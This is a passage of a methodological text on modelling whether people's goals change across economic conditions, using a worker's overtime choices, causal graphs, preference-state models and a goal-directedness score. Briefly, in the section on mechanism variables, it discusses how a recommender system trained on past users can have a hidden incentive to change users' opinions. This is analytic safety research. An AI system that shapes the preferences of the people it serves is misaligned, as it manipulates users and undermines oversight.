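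In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for people who learn from experience. If 60 percent of overtime shifts go well but a worker fails to register one good shift in three, the worker's choices will follow exactly the same pattern as those of an unbiased worker in a warehouse where only 40 percent of shifts go well. An observer who sees only the choices can only guess which worker made them, however long the record.

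Biechy and colleagues also show that intervening can help. Someone with confirmation bias who is already confident that overtime goes well discounts the bad shifts. If the observer arranges a long enough run of bad shifts, an unbiased worker gives up overtime and the biased one keeps doing it. This test doesn't help identify the worker who overlooks one good shift in three, because that worker registers bad shifts correctly. An intervention is useful only if the competing explanations predict different responses to it. The proof also assumes that both kinds of worker learn and choose by the same known rule, and Armstrong and Mindermann say that observers can't infer this sort of assumption from the data.

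### Hold beliefs and budgets fixed

The modeller should start by finding offers that the worker would accept under one explanation and refuse under another. The firm could make or describe three such offers during the recession.

| Offer | New goal | New belief | Tighter budget | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same shift again, three days later | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Often switches |
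| The shift, with all jobs guaranteed for two years | Accepts | Refuses | Accepts | No consistent effect |
| The shift, after a grant restores the household's income | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses | No consistent effect |

A real worker may be partly frightened and partly short of money, so the answers will rarely fit a single explanation. If many workers answer, though, the drop in acceptances under each offer roughly shows how much each explanation contributes. The drop that remains when jobs and incomes are both secure is the best evidence of a new goal, provided the workers believe the guarantee.

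Dorlöchter and Amann (2021), in *Risk preferences and economic shocks*, used this approach to find out why investors become cautious after a crash. A crash makes people both poorer and more pessimistic about returns, so they changed wealth and kept returns fixed. They asked 194 economics students in Germany to imagine investing everything they owned for five years. For a student with 10,000 euros, the risky investment would end at either 24,000 or 9,000 euros. At each of five odds of success, the students named the certain sum they would find equally attractive. The students then imagined losing 20 percent of their wealth and answered again. The student with 8,000 euros left now faced 22,000 or 7,000 euros, so the possible gain, the possible loss and the odds had not changed.

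Dorlöchter and Amann fitted a utility function to the answer each student gave about the even odds before the loss, and checked how well it predicted the other answers. They left out 23 students who appeared indifferent to risk. Of the remaining 171, 86 moved towards more risk after the loss and 85 towards less, and the overall shift was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). The researchers conclude that investors' caution after the 2008 crisis probably came from a changed view of risks and returns, while their risk preferences stayed much the same.

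The experiment is good evidence that a loss of wealth does not make most people much more averse to risk when the odds stay the same, but it is weaker evidence that nobody changes. Dorlöchter and Amann ignored shifts of up to 10 percent. Of the 57 students who shifted by more than that, 37 became more cautious and 20 became bolder. Chance alone would produce a split that uneven only about 3 percent of the time, although this comparison was made after the fact. The researchers acknowledge that a small group may have become more averse to risk.

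Each student also had only a 1 in 50 chance of being paid for one of the answers, and the loss was imaginary, so the design leaves out the fear that a real crisis can cause. Fear may matter more than money here. Dorlöchter and Amann describe an experiment by Cohn and colleagues (2015) in which financial professionals took fewer risks when confronted with an economic shock, although they lost nothing. In the Italian bank survey by Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, risk aversion rose after 2008 even among clients who had not lost money. Tighter budgets do not explain either result, but both could reflect a changed preference or a changed sense of danger.

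### Repeat identical questions

Before interpreting a changed answer, a modeller needs to know how often people change their answers when nothing relevant has happened. The kidney study by Keswani and colleagues gives the most detailed figures. In each session, its 404 participants judged 60 pairs of patients, including the six repeated pairs. The researchers shuffled the order of the patients and their features each time so that participants wouldn't recognise the repeats.

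Keswani and colleagues measured two kinds of instability. One is response instability, which is how often people depart from their usual answer when they see the same pair repeatedly. Someone who sees a pair ten times and picks the same patient eight times has a response instability of 20 percent. Response instability averaged 6–20 percent and was lowest for pairs in which seven of the eight features favoured the same patient.

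Model instability is change in the rule behind a person's answers. To measure it, the researchers fitted a separate model to each person's answers from each session, and checked how often a person's models from two sessions agreed about 10,000 new pairs. They then corrected the score for chance. If two models agree 80 percent of the time and chance alone would give 50 percent, the score is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.6. Scores tended to fall as the time between sessions grew, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

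These measures overlap. Sixty answers are few for estimating eight weights, so a person who answers carelessly will produce a different model each time even if their values never change. The decline in scores over time is better evidence of a real change in values, because steady carelessness would lower all the scores equally.

Keswani and colleagues divided the participants at the median of each measure, which gave four groups:

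| Group | People | How their decisions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Stable answers, stable models | 147 | Relied more and more on the features that mattered most to them |
| Stable answers, unstable models | 49 | Also came to rely on fewer features, from a more complex start |
| Unstable answers, stable models | 55 | Kept using many features, with little change in their weights |
| Unstable answers, unstable models | 153 | Kept using many features, but changed their weights a great deal |

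The 55 people with unstable answers and stable models look like people with fixed values who answer noisily. The people who simplified their decisions are much harder to interpret. They may have worked out what they cared about, or they may have been tired and looking for a shortcut. Keswani and colleagues want AI systems to follow the first kind of change and ignore the second, but they acknowledge that choices alone don't distinguish the two. They argue that the instability is not just random, since people changed their answers more often on the pairs they found difficult. But the formula for noisy choice also predicts this, because a little noise is enough to reverse the answer when two options are almost equally good.

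People who were unstable on both measures were harder to predict than people who were stable on both, but the size of the gap depended on the kind of model. The unstable group's error rate was 16 percentage points higher with a neural network trained on each person's own answers. It was 5 points higher with a language model trained on everyone's answers together, though that model made more errors for every group. The unstable group's errors also rose over time. The rise was statistically significant for models trained on the first, third or fourth session, and narrowly missed significance for the second. A fixed amount of noise would have kept the error rate level, so something about these people was changing, though it may only have been their attention.

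Participants who completed all five sessions took about 201 hours on average, or just over eight days, so the study shows short-run instability but provides little evidence about the effects of a recession or a change in social norms. The participants were also laypeople making imaginary decisions, whereas a worker who accepts or refuses real shifts has more reason to be consistent.

Short-run figures are still useful as a baseline. Suppose workers give an answer other than their usual one 10 percent of the time. Two answers to the same question will then disagree 18 percent of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9) even if nobody changes. If 40 percent of workers answer differently in the recession than in the boom, the share *c* whose usual answer changed satisfies 0.40 = 0.18(1 − *c*) + 0.82*c*, which gives about 34 percent. This assumes that workers are no more careless in a recession, so the modeller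 should repeat questions in both periods.

It also helps to ask how strong a preference is. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of AI responses, then compared the same pairs again three days later. They were less likely to pick the same response if they had first called it only "slightly better". The researchers used only the "much better" judgments to test their models.

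Repeating a question will not catch every problem, so Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, recommend also rewording it and changing the order of the options. People whose answers vary at random may have no opinion at all, and people whose answers vary with the wording may be making one up on the spot. Such answers can change what an AI system learns. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent people from two sets of human feedback, the majority view of whether content was harmful reversed for 18.6 percent of prompts.

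### Ask people what they expect

A modeller can also measure beliefs directly. Dorlöchter and Amann describe a study by Weber, Weber and Nosic (2013), who repeatedly surveyed customers of a British online broker between September 2008 and June 2009. Changes in how much risk the customers took coincided with changes in the risks and returns they expected, while their measured risk preferences stayed the same. If the researchers had recorded only trades, they could have mistaken a change in expectations for a change in risk preferences.

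To test the belief explanation for overtime, the firm needs to ask the worker how likely a layoff is if they take extra shifts and how likely it is if they don't. A general fear of layoffs is not enough, because it gives the worker no reason to think overtime protects the job. If the worker believes the shift lowers the chance of a layoff by one percentage point, and a layoff would cost 8,000 dollars, the modeller can add 80 dollars to the value of the shift and see whether 40 dollars an hour still explains the choice. If the two probabilities are equal, this version of the belief explanation fails. A frightened worker might still take overtime to build up savings, so the questionnaire should ask about that too.

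Stated expectations can be unreliable too. Workers who have already given up their evenings may exaggerate the danger to justify it, so the firm should ask before it offers the shifts. Asking people afterwards why they changed is riskier still, because they may explain a choice they never made. Keswani and colleagues suggest collecting people's reasons as well as their choices, but in an experiment reported in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), people who rated AI responses did not notice when the researchers had swapped their recorded preferences.

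### Use more than one measure

One measure can show a change that another contradicts. *On the Stability of Risk Preferences* (Adema, Nikolka and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 303 students from Czechia, India, Mexico and Spain in 2019 and again during the pandemic, in the winter of 2020–21. The students rated their own willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. They also chose how much of a possible 100-euro prize to put into an investment that was equally likely to lose the money or return 2.5 times as much.

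The students' average rating of their own willingness to take risks fell from 5.98 to 5.59, but their average investment rose from 41.9 to 48.4 euros. Both changes were statistically significant, so a researcher who had used only one of these questions would have reported a clear shift toward or away from risk, depending on the question.

Adema and colleagues suggest that the questions cover different things. The rating covers every kind of risk, including risks to health, which were a common worry in 2020. The investment involves only money and has stated odds. If so, the students may have become more careful about infection and bolder with small sums. Or they may have been as willing to take risks as before, but now thought of more dangerous situations when they read the word "risk". Only about one in seven of the original respondents answered the later survey, although the researchers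 found no sign that this explains the result.

People can misunderstand a question and still answer it consistently, so repeating the question would not reveal the misunderstanding. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of raters judging whether a response is "helpful", which one person may take to mean informative and another comforting. Similarly, a worker asked whether they are "willing" to do overtime may be thinking of loyalty to the team instead of how much they value a free evening.

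The most useful comparison for the worker is between what they will pay to save time and what they will pay for other things. If a free hour has lost value, the worker will pay less for anything that saves time, such as a faster bus to work, but as much as before for a new phone. If the budget is tighter and each dollar matters 1.67 times as much, both prices should fall by the same proportion, so a worker who would have paid 500 dollars for the phone will now pay about 300. Fear of a layoff can also lower both prices, because a frightened worker wants to save. We can therefore use the phone price to tell a new goal from money worries, and then the job guarantee to tell fear of a layoff from a tighter budget.

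### Look for shocks that people did not choose

Even if a worker now values a free hour less, the recession may not be the reason. The worker may have come to care more about money first and then taken on a large mortgage, in which case the tight budget is a result of the new goal. Or something else, such as a new baby, may have both strained the budget and changed what an evening at home is worth.

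*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) describes how common causes distort data on AI systems. Medical experts tend to ask a chatbot specialised questions, and they also tend to like technical answers. If users write their own questions and then rate the responses, a model could learn that specialised questions call for technical answers, when the preference actually comes from the users' expertise. The paper points out that assigning questions to people at random breaks the link between expertise and question type. A firm has the same problem if supervisors offer overtime mainly to workers who have hinted that they want it. It can solve this by choosing at random whom to ask.

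Experimenters can assign small gains and losses at random, but not recessions. An experiment on risk preferences, listed in the AEA RCT Registry and run from April to September 2025, varied participants' starting money independently of the income shocks they received. This lets researchers separate the effect of having little money from the effect of having just lost some. Outside the laboratory, researchers rely on events that individuals don't cause, such as earthquakes and regional slumps.

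A shock that people didn't choose rules out reverse causation, and it rules out common causes if it strikes people regardless of what they were like beforehand. It isn't enough to identify which of the four explanations is correct, because a recession can frighten people, cut their incomes and exhaust them at the same time. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar make the general point that if two factors always occur together in the data, no method can separate their effects. The firm therefore needs workers who experienced some of these effects but not others. Some may have contracts that protect them from layoffs, and others may have partners whose wages the recession didn't affect. If workers with both kinds of protection also start accepting overtime, neither fear of a layoff nor a tighter budget is likely to be the reason.

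## Where a changing goal belongs in the causal graph

Suppose the firm finds that even workers with secure jobs and steady household incomes take more overtime in the recession. The modeller then has good reason to draw an arrow from the economy to what workers want, but the arrow could end in several places. Where it ends affects what the model predicts once the recession is over and which interventions the firm can use the model to study.

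### Put the condition in the utility function

The simplest option is to keep one utility function and add the condition *c* as an input, giving U(x, c), where *x* is the outcome. For the worker, utility is pay minus v(c) times the hours worked, with v equal to 40 dollars in a boom and 20 in a recession. This adds an arrow from the economy to utility in the graph. Knowing the state of the economy is now useful to the worker, because it affects how much a free evening is worth. The best policy is to refuse the work in booms and accept it in recessions.

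With this model, the firm can work out that do(economy = recession) makes the worker accept overtime from the first week. The firm cannot study a change in what the worker wants while the economy stays the same, because the graph has no variable for that. The model's prediction also depends only on the current economy, so it is the same in the first week of a recession as in the fifth year, and a recession that ended yesterday does not affect it today.

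Whether the goal has changed here depends partly on how we describe it. The value of a free hour has halved, but the function U(x, c) has not changed, so someone who believes that tastes never change can accept this model too.

### Give the worker a preference state

The modeller can instead let the preference state θ depend on its own previous value. The next θ is drawn from P(θ(t+1) | θ(t), c(t), a(t)), where a(t) is what the worker or the scheduler did at time *t*. The current θ determines the utility function U_θ(x). In the worker's graph, arrows run from this year's θ, economy and actions to next year's θ, and from θ to utility and the choice about overtime.

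The firm can now study what happens if a recession lasts two years instead of five, or if it intervenes on a(t) by having the scheduler withhold overtime for a year. A dynamic reward MDP has this structure, with an AI system's actions as a(t).

Kanwal and Tran add two variables. One is the person's beliefs, which change alongside θ but are modelled separately, so that a fear of layoffs isn't mistaken for a new goal. The other is how a system presents information and options. The scheduler decides which shifts to offer, but designers decide whether "accept" is the default button in the app. Separating the two decisions lets the firm work out how much of a change comes from the algorithm and how much from the interface.

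Nobody can observe θ directly, so researchers infer it from behaviour. *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues, 2023) does this for people who are learning to operate a robot arm. The method searches for the starting θ and the updating rule that make the person's recorded actions most probable, assuming that the person acts roughly optimally given the current θ. Each new θ implies a new plan, and computing one at every time step is hard, so the paper approximates the physics as linear and the person's rewards as quadratic. In this framework, θ can be a goal, a set of priorities or a belief about how the robot moves. The modeller has to decide beforehand which of these it represents, because a good fit shows only that something in the person's head changed.

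Cao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Matters Now*, give artificial agents a similar hidden state, a set of weights on competing objectives. The weights depend on their previous values and on situational factors such as urgency. In one simulation, an agent in a food queue weighs its need for energy against the unfairness of cutting in. After sudden changes, agents that kept updating their weights did better than agents with fixed weights. But Cao and colleagues don't model the situational factors explicitly, so these appear only through changes in the weights. A firm that copied this design could track its workers' priorities, but it couldn't calculate the effect of do(economy = recession), because the economy wouldn't be in the graph.

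### Wait for the condition to end

We can tell these two representations apart by watching what happens after a recession. Suppose that θ(t+1) = 0.9θ(t) + 0.1c(t), where *c* is 1 in a recession year and 0 in a normal one, and that the worker values a free hour at 40 − 20θ dollars. Starting from θ = 0, five recession years raise θ to 1 − 0.9⁵, or 0.41. Five normal years then lower it to 0.41 × 0.9⁵, or 0.24, so the worker still values a free hour at only about 35 dollars. With a utility function that depends only on the current condition, the value returns to 40 dollars as soon as the recession ends.

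| | θ | Value of a free hour, with memory | Value of a free hour, without memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the recession | 0 | $40.00 | $40 |
| After one recession year | 0.10 | $38.00 | $20 |
| After five recession years | 0.41 | $31.81 | $20 |
| One normal year later | 0.37 | $32.63 | $40 |
| Five normal years later | 0.24 | $35.16 | $40 |

The firm would miss all this if it looked only at who accepts the standard shift. That shift pays 30 dollars an hour, and with memory the value of a free hour never falls below 31.81 dollars, so the worker refuses throughout. The firm needs to vary the pay, or ask for the lowest rate the worker would take.

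Some studies of disasters and crises come close to this test. The shaking in Japan lasted minutes, but its effect on men was undiminished five years later. Modelling that requires a memory, probably a longer one than in this example, where only 59 percent of an effect remains after five years. The quicker return among the French students suggests a much shorter memory. The results from Burkina Faso are harder to use because the pandemic hadn't clearly ended by the last interviews.

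A slow return can also come from a condition that outlasts the official recession. Unemployment may stay high for years, and a household may still be paying off debts. The modeller should check that these have returned to normal before concluding that θ has a memory. Annual surveys also can't detect a memory that fades within a month.

### Let the goal switch suddenly

Some people's goals may change suddenly instead of drifting. In a regime-switching model, the worker is in one of a few regimes, each with its own utility function U_s(x). The probability of moving from regime *i* to regime *j* is P(s(t+1) = j | s(t) = i, c(t)). For example, the worker might value a free hour at 40 dollars in a boom regime and 20 dollars in a recession regime. The arrows are the same as for θ, but the economy now affects the probability of switching regimes.

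Suppose a worker in the boom regime has a 10 percent chance of switching to the recession regime in each recession year, and a worker in the recession regime has a 10 percent chance of switching back in each normal year. After five recession years, 41 percent of workers have switched. Five normal years later, 24 percent are still in the recession regime. Both percentages are the same as before, and so is the average value of a free hour, which is 31.81 dollars after five recession years. A modeller who has only averages therefore can't tell whether each worker's goal drifts gradually or jumps from one regime to the other.

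The difference matters when the firm sets pay. If it offers 32 dollars an hour after five recession years, every worker accepts in the gradual model, but only 41 percent accept in the switching model. The firm could use individual records to tell which model is right, because in the switching model nobody ever values a free hour at 32 dollars. But a single recession gives each worker few chances to switch, so the firm would need records from many workers to estimate the switching probabilities precisely.

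The same equations also give different predictions for a single person. Under do(economy = recession) for five years, the gradual model predicts that a worker's goal will have changed partway, while the switching model gives a 41 percent chance that it will have changed completely.

### Keep the values and move the priorities

Another possibility is that people's ultimate values stay fixed while their priorities change. In *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) build artificial agents this way. Each agent has one fixed high-level goal, such as surviving as long as possible, and several lower-level objectives, such as energy, safety and achievement. The weights on these objectives are a function of the current situation, w(t) = e(s(t)). Liu, Tan and colleagues first train one network to act well under many weightings. They then freeze it and train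 a second network to choose the weights, rewarding the second network only for the high-level goal.

These agents learned to put energy first, and to turn to achievement once they could no longer replenish their energy. Nobody programmed them to look for energy when it is low. In the survival task, they outperformed agents with fixed weights.

For the worker, the fixed goal might be a secure and happy household, with money and free time as the lower-level objectives. If we count money in units of 30 dollars, the pay for an hour of overtime, the worker's weights are 0.43 on money and 0.57 on free time in a boom, and 0.60 and 0.40 in a recession. An hour of overtime therefore changes utility by −0.14 in the boom and +0.20 in the recession. The arrows run from the economy to the household's situation, then to the weights, and then to utility, but none runs into the fixed goal.

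The advantage of this model is that it can cover situations outside the data. If the firm pays off a worker's debts, the modeller can work out which weights would now best serve the household, even if no worker in the records has had such help. But this works only if the modeller has the right fixed goal. The modeller is also tempted to make that goal so vague that no behaviour could count against it, and so should write down in advance what would show that the goal had changed.

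Weights that depend only on the current situation return to normal as soon as the situation does. Kanwal and Tran describe layers that can each change over time: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. Suppose, for illustration, that wants keep half of their previous level each year, practical goals 90 percent and values 99 percent. Five recession years would then move wants 97 percent of the way to their recession level, practical goals 41 percent and values only 5 percent.

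Layers can also conflict with each other. Kanwal and Tran give the example of someone who works to support a family, until the extra work starts to undermine their family life. They suggest measuring the conflict by how different the person's actions would be under each layer. A single utility function would show only that the worker accepts the extra work.

### Attach a variable to the utility function itself

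*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) pairs every variable in a causal graph with a mechanism variable, which sets how the original variable depends on its direct causes. The mechanism of a decision is the person's decision rule. The mechanism of a utility, written Ũ, is the utility function, so utility follows P(U | x, Ũ). For the worker, Ũ would be *v*, the value of a free hour. The idea builds on the causal games of Lewis Hammond and colleagues, which are causal influence diagrams that can include several decision-makers.

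In one example, a mouse on ice chooses whether to go left or right. It ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.70. If someone lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1 and the mouse knows this, it goes left and still gets the cheese 70 percent of the time. A mouse that doesn't know keeps going right and gets the cheese 30 percent of the time.

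This distinction between announced and unannounced changes is useful for the firm. In an ordinary causal graph, do(pay = 240) has no effect on whether the worker accepts a shift, because pay comes after the choice. That is correct if the firm doubles the pay without telling anyone. If the firm announces the increase beforehand, it changes the mechanism of pay, and the worker's decision rule changes in response. At 240 dollars a shift, even a worker who values a free hour at 40 dollars accepts.

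The goal can change too, if we draw an arrow into Ũ. But the definition that Kenton and colleagues use doesn't allow arrows from ordinary variables to mechanisms, so a recession can affect Ũ only if it is a setting that stays the same over many repetitions of the choice. This works reasonably well for the worker, who may get hundreds of offers of overtime during one recession. The modeller can treat the recession as a setting of the economy's mechanism and draw the arrow from that mechanism to Ũ. The firm can then study how the worker's rule responds to do(Ũ = 20), which lowers the value of a free hour in the middle of a boom.

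A common way to check whether an AI system is safe is to draw a causal influence diagram and use it to identify which variables the system has an incentive to control. Kenton and colleagues show that this method is reliable only if no arrows run into the mechanisms of non-decision variables. The arrow from the economy to Ũ breaks this condition, and converting the graph back into an ordinary influence diagram removes the arrow.

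In one example, a recommender system is scored on the clicks it predicts from a model of the user's original opinions. An earlier analysis of the diagram concluded that the system has no incentive to change those opinions. But if the developers trained the click predictor on past users, the way people respond to recommendations affects the predictor, and through it the system's policy. The ordinary diagram is the same whether or not the predictor was trained this way.

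The framework also assumes that we know how to measure and set every mechanism. That is easy for the location of cheese, but nobody has a procedure for setting a person's utility function, so for humans do(Ũ = 20) is mostly a thought experiment.

### The case for fixed tastes

A slow return after a recession doesn't prove that tastes have changed. Stigler and Becker (1977) showed in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* how behaviour can depend on the past even when the utility function is fixed. They assume that tastes, like the Rocky Mountains, stay the same from year to year and are the same for everyone, so they look for changes in prices or incomes instead. They grant that this assumption can't be proved directly, and ask economists to judge it by how much it explains.

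They make the assumption more plausible by defining tastes over what a household produces for itself rather than over the goods it buys. The household's utility is U(Z₁, …, Z_m), where each Z is something, such as a pleasant evening, that it produces from purchased goods, time and skill. The relevant price of Z is the household's cost of producing a little more of it. Suppose the worker's friends can't afford to go out in a recession. A free hour then produces less enjoyment, so it is worth less, even though the worker likes company as much as before.

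Past behaviour can affect later choices by changing how much a person enjoys an activity, even though the utility function U stays the same. In Stigler and Becker's main example, the enjoyment a person gets from music depends on the time spent listening and on a stock of musical knowledge built up by past listening, which they call consumption capital. As people listen more, they enjoy each hour more, and they may listen more as a result. With heroin, past use reduces the stock, so the person needs more of the drug for the same euphoria. Similarly, a worker who spends five years on overtime may lose touch with friends and drop out of the football team. When the boom returns, free evenings are less enjoyable than they used to be, so the worker keeps accepting shifts.

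People may also be slow to change because decisions take effort. Stigler and Becker consider a shopper who stays with one supplier as its price rises and must decide how often to compare prices. The best number of purchases between searches is roughly √(2C/δp), where C is the cost of a search, p is the price and δ is the rate at which the price rises with each purchase. If a search costs 20 dollars, the item costs 10 dollars and the price rises by 1 percent each time, the shopper should search every 20 purchases. A worker could likewise keep taking overtime for a while after a recession without reconsidering it.

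On the same account, advertising changes how much people think they get from a product, and therefore the price they think they are paying for what they really want. By this reasoning, a scheduler that sends messages about layoffs makes a worker think a shift adds more to their job security, while the worker's tastes stay the same.

### The replies

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* lists four reasons to think that preferences really change: models with changing preferences have explained a lot of behaviour, people's wants vary with their hormones and blood sugar, people notice their own tastes changing, and self-restraint makes little sense unless people can plan what they will want later. Stigler and Becker should take the first reason most seriously, since they asked for their assumption of stable preferences to be judged by its results.

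In the economist Robert Pollak's models of habit from the 1970s, for example, people get utility only from what they consume above a level they have become used to, and that level rises with their past consumption. Suppose a household's utility is log(income − *b*), where *b* is half of last year's weekly income. A household that has always had 1,600 dollars a week has 800 above *b*. If overtime raised its income to 2,000 dollars last year, *b* is 1,000, and going back to 1,600 leaves only 600. An extra dollar then adds a third more utility than it would have without last year's overtime, which gives the household a reason to keep working overtime.

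Pollak called this a change in tastes, but Stigler and Becker could use the same equation and call *b* a stock of consumption capital. This weakens their complaint that explanations based on changed tastes are ad hoc, because a modeller who can't measure the stock can invent one after the fact as easily as a new taste. Assuming fixed tastes is much more useful when it leads someone to check a price or a debt that the firm can record than when it only leads to another hidden variable.

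Samuel Bowles argued in a 1998 survey that markets and other institutions shape people's preferences. He drew on work by the sociologist Melvin Kohn, who found that people who direct their own work come to value self-direction more, including in their children. The simpler reading of this finding is that the job changed what parents want, though the change could also be described as a new skill or a new belief about what helps children succeed.

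In the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's model, a fixed utility function can account for changes in belief, such as the worker's fear of a layoff. The utility of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. News about layoffs can therefore make working a shift more attractive without changing how much the worker values each outcome.

Bradley (2009), in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, examines how much preference change Stigler and Becker's position can explain. In the simplest of his models, people only get new information. In the second, their underlying beliefs can also change, and in the third, the most general, their fundamental desires can change too. Stigler and Becker's position requires that we never need the third model.

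*Preference Change* (Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues, 2015) describes a case in which the goal itself seems to change. A smoker quits because friends keep nagging, but still craves cigarettes. After some months, the craving has turned into a dislike of smoking, although the person has learned nothing new about cigarettes. In another example, someone who prefers fish to soup tries a soup with turmeric, which they had never heard of, and now prefers that soup to fish. This person did learn something, but a model with a fixed list of outcomes would have no place for turmeric soup. The same could happen if a firm introduces a kind of shift that nobody has worked before, and the modeller would then have to add to the graph.

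Sven Ove Hansson's 1995 model describes how a person's other preferences change when one of them does. Suppose a worker prefers a free evening to an evening shift, and an evening shift to a weekend shift. If the worker comes to prefer the weekend shift to the free evening, the three preferences form a circle, so at least one of the old ones has to go. The worker might now rank the evening shift first or last. Hansson's model restores consistency while changing as little as possible, but here each ranking gives up one of the old preferences, so the modeller needs to know which of them the worker holds more firmly. Grüne-Yanoff's *Preference change and conservatism* (2013) compares this approach with Bradley's, and criticises Bradley's as unrealistic and as leaving out an important way in which preferences change. Cadilhac and colleagues point out that Hansson's model doesn't include beliefs,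 so it can't explain a preference that changes because a belief did.

### What a fixed utility function leaves open

We can always rewrite a changing goal as a fixed one by adding enough history to the utility function. If θ depends on the history *h* of past conditions and actions, we can define U*(x, h) as U_θ(x) for the θ that *h* produces. The two models then predict the same choice about every shift. A modeller who only wants predictions can therefore use whichever is easier to fit.

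They can differ on which outcomes are better for the worker. The 1985 essay *Prospects for the Elimination of Tastes from Economics and Ethics* points out that economists use tastes both to predict choices and to judge arrangements. U* predicts choices well. To judge arrangements, we would need to know whether the worker is better off with the history that made free time matter less. We can't learn this from the worker's choices about shifts, because we could add any number to U* for a given history without changing which shift is best. The comparison between histories would then depend on a number that the modeller picked.

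Cadilhac and colleagues discuss two cases from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn that have the same decision tree but seem to call for different choices. In one, a person excited about an expensive holiday can book it now or wait until morning, when there is a 50 percent chance they will no longer think it worth the price. In the other, a person at a market thinks the goods are overpriced and can ignore the sellers or listen to them, with a 50 percent chance of being talked into buying. It seems wise to wait in the first case and to ignore the sellers in the second. The change of mind would come from calmer thought in the first case and from sales pressure in the second, and a utility function that records only the final outcomes leaves out this difference.

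The same issue arises if overtime makes a worker care less about free evenings. Bowles concluded more generally that we can't coherently evaluate an institution that changes people's preferences while treating those preferences as given. A separate θ makes it clear that the firm has a choice about which preferences to use, but doesn't determine which it should use.

### Which representation to use

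| Representation | Suitable data and purpose | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Condition in the utility function, U(x, c) | Short-term predictions from records of choices in both booms and recessions | Can't represent effects that outlast the condition |
| Preference state with memory, θ | Repeated measurements of the same people, including after the condition has ended; studying whether an AI system influences goals | Hard to separate from slow changes in beliefs, savings or skills |
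| Regime switching | Individual records in which people's choices jump | Each person switches rarely, so the estimates are rough |
| Fixed values with changing priorities | Predictions for new situations; cases where people feel torn | Relies on a fixed goal that nobody can observe |
| Mechanism variable, Ũ | Comparing announced and unannounced changes; checking an AI system's incentives | Assumes that we can measure and set a person's utility function |

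If the firm has shift records from only one boom and one recession, it should start with U(x, c). Those records contain no information about what happens after a recession, so any figure for the memory of θ would be a guess. But the firm should keep recording the lowest pay each worker would accept for at least a few years into the next boom, because it would need those data to move to a model with memory.

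The model's purpose can matter more than the data, though. A scheduler that sends messages to workers may be changing what they want, and a model without a(t) can't represent that effect. In this case, the firm should include θ from the beginning and try a range of values for θ's memory, even if it can't yet estimate them well.

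## How to test a model of someone's goals across conditions

Once the firm has decided where to put the worker's goal in the graph, it needs to check that the goal predicts what the worker does. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which MacDermott and colleagues built on Dennett's idea, gives a score for this by comparing predictions based on a supposed goal with predictions based on chance. The score applies only to the conditions in the data, so the firm also needs a way to test the model under other conditions.

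### How MEG works

The modeller starts by choosing which variable in the causal graph is the decision and which outcomes the supposed utility function depends on. In MacDermott and colleagues' main example, cheese lies to the left or right of a mouse with equal probability, and the mouse moves towards it or away from it. The direction is the decision, and utility is +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

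To predict behaviour from a utility function, we also need to know how good the mouse is at getting what it wants. A perfect mouse would have an average utility of 1, and a mouse that moved at random would have an average of 0. For each achievable average, the modeller finds the most random policy that achieves it, called the maximum entropy policy. This way, the modeller assumes nothing about the mouse except its goal and its level of success. For a single decision, the policy has the same form as the noisy choices discussed earlier. The mouse moves towards the cheese with probability e^β/(e^β + e^(−β)), where a higher β means more consistent choices.

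Finally, the modeller picks the maximum entropy policy that best predicts what the mouse actually did, and compares it with a random guess:

MEG = max over *q* of E[ln *q*(D | O) − ln(1/*n*)]

Here D is the decision, O is what the decision-maker observes, *n* is the number of options, and *q* is any of the maximum entropy policies. E is the average over the mouse's actual behaviour. If there are several decisions, we add up their terms. The result is in nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms.

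Suppose the mouse moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The policy that predicts this best also moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8, which requires β = ln 2. The average log probability of its predictions is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. A coin toss would average ln 0.5, or −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19 nats. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

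MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for the goal over random behaviour. At 0.19 nats per choice, ten choices are typically about seven times as probable if the mouse wants cheese as if it moves at random.

### A low score can mean a missing condition

Suppose the worker now takes overtime with probability 0.8 in a recession and 0.2 in a boom, and half the records come from each. If the worker has a fixed goal of overtime, utility is +1 for working the extra shift and −1 for going home in both conditions. Every maximum entropy policy for this goal therefore gives overtime the same probability in booms and recessions. The best single probability is the worker's overall rate, 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. This predicts the worker's choices no better than a coin toss, so the fixed goal scores 0.

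Now suppose the goal depends on the economy. Utility is +1 for overtime in a recession or a free evening in a boom, and −1 otherwise. The worker chooses the higher-utility option 80 percent of the time in both conditions. The economy has the same role here as the position of the cheese in the mouse example, so the calculation is the same and the score is 0.19.

A modeller who tested only the fixed goal might have concluded that the worker accepts shifts at random. MacDermott and colleagues describe a similar problem with systems that follow instructions, whose goals can be fully detected only if the utility function can depend on the instruction. An assistant that books flights when asked for flights and hotels when asked for hotels does not consistently prefer either. Before deciding that someone has no goal, the modeller should therefore split the records by each condition that might matter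 and recalculate the score.

### A respectable score can fail in a new condition

The fixed-goal model scores much higher if 90 percent of the records come from booms. The worker's overall rate of overtime is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26, so the model predicts overtime with probability 0.26. The average log probability is 0.26 ln 0.26 + 0.74 ln 0.74, or −0.57, and the score is 0.69 − 0.57 = 0.12.

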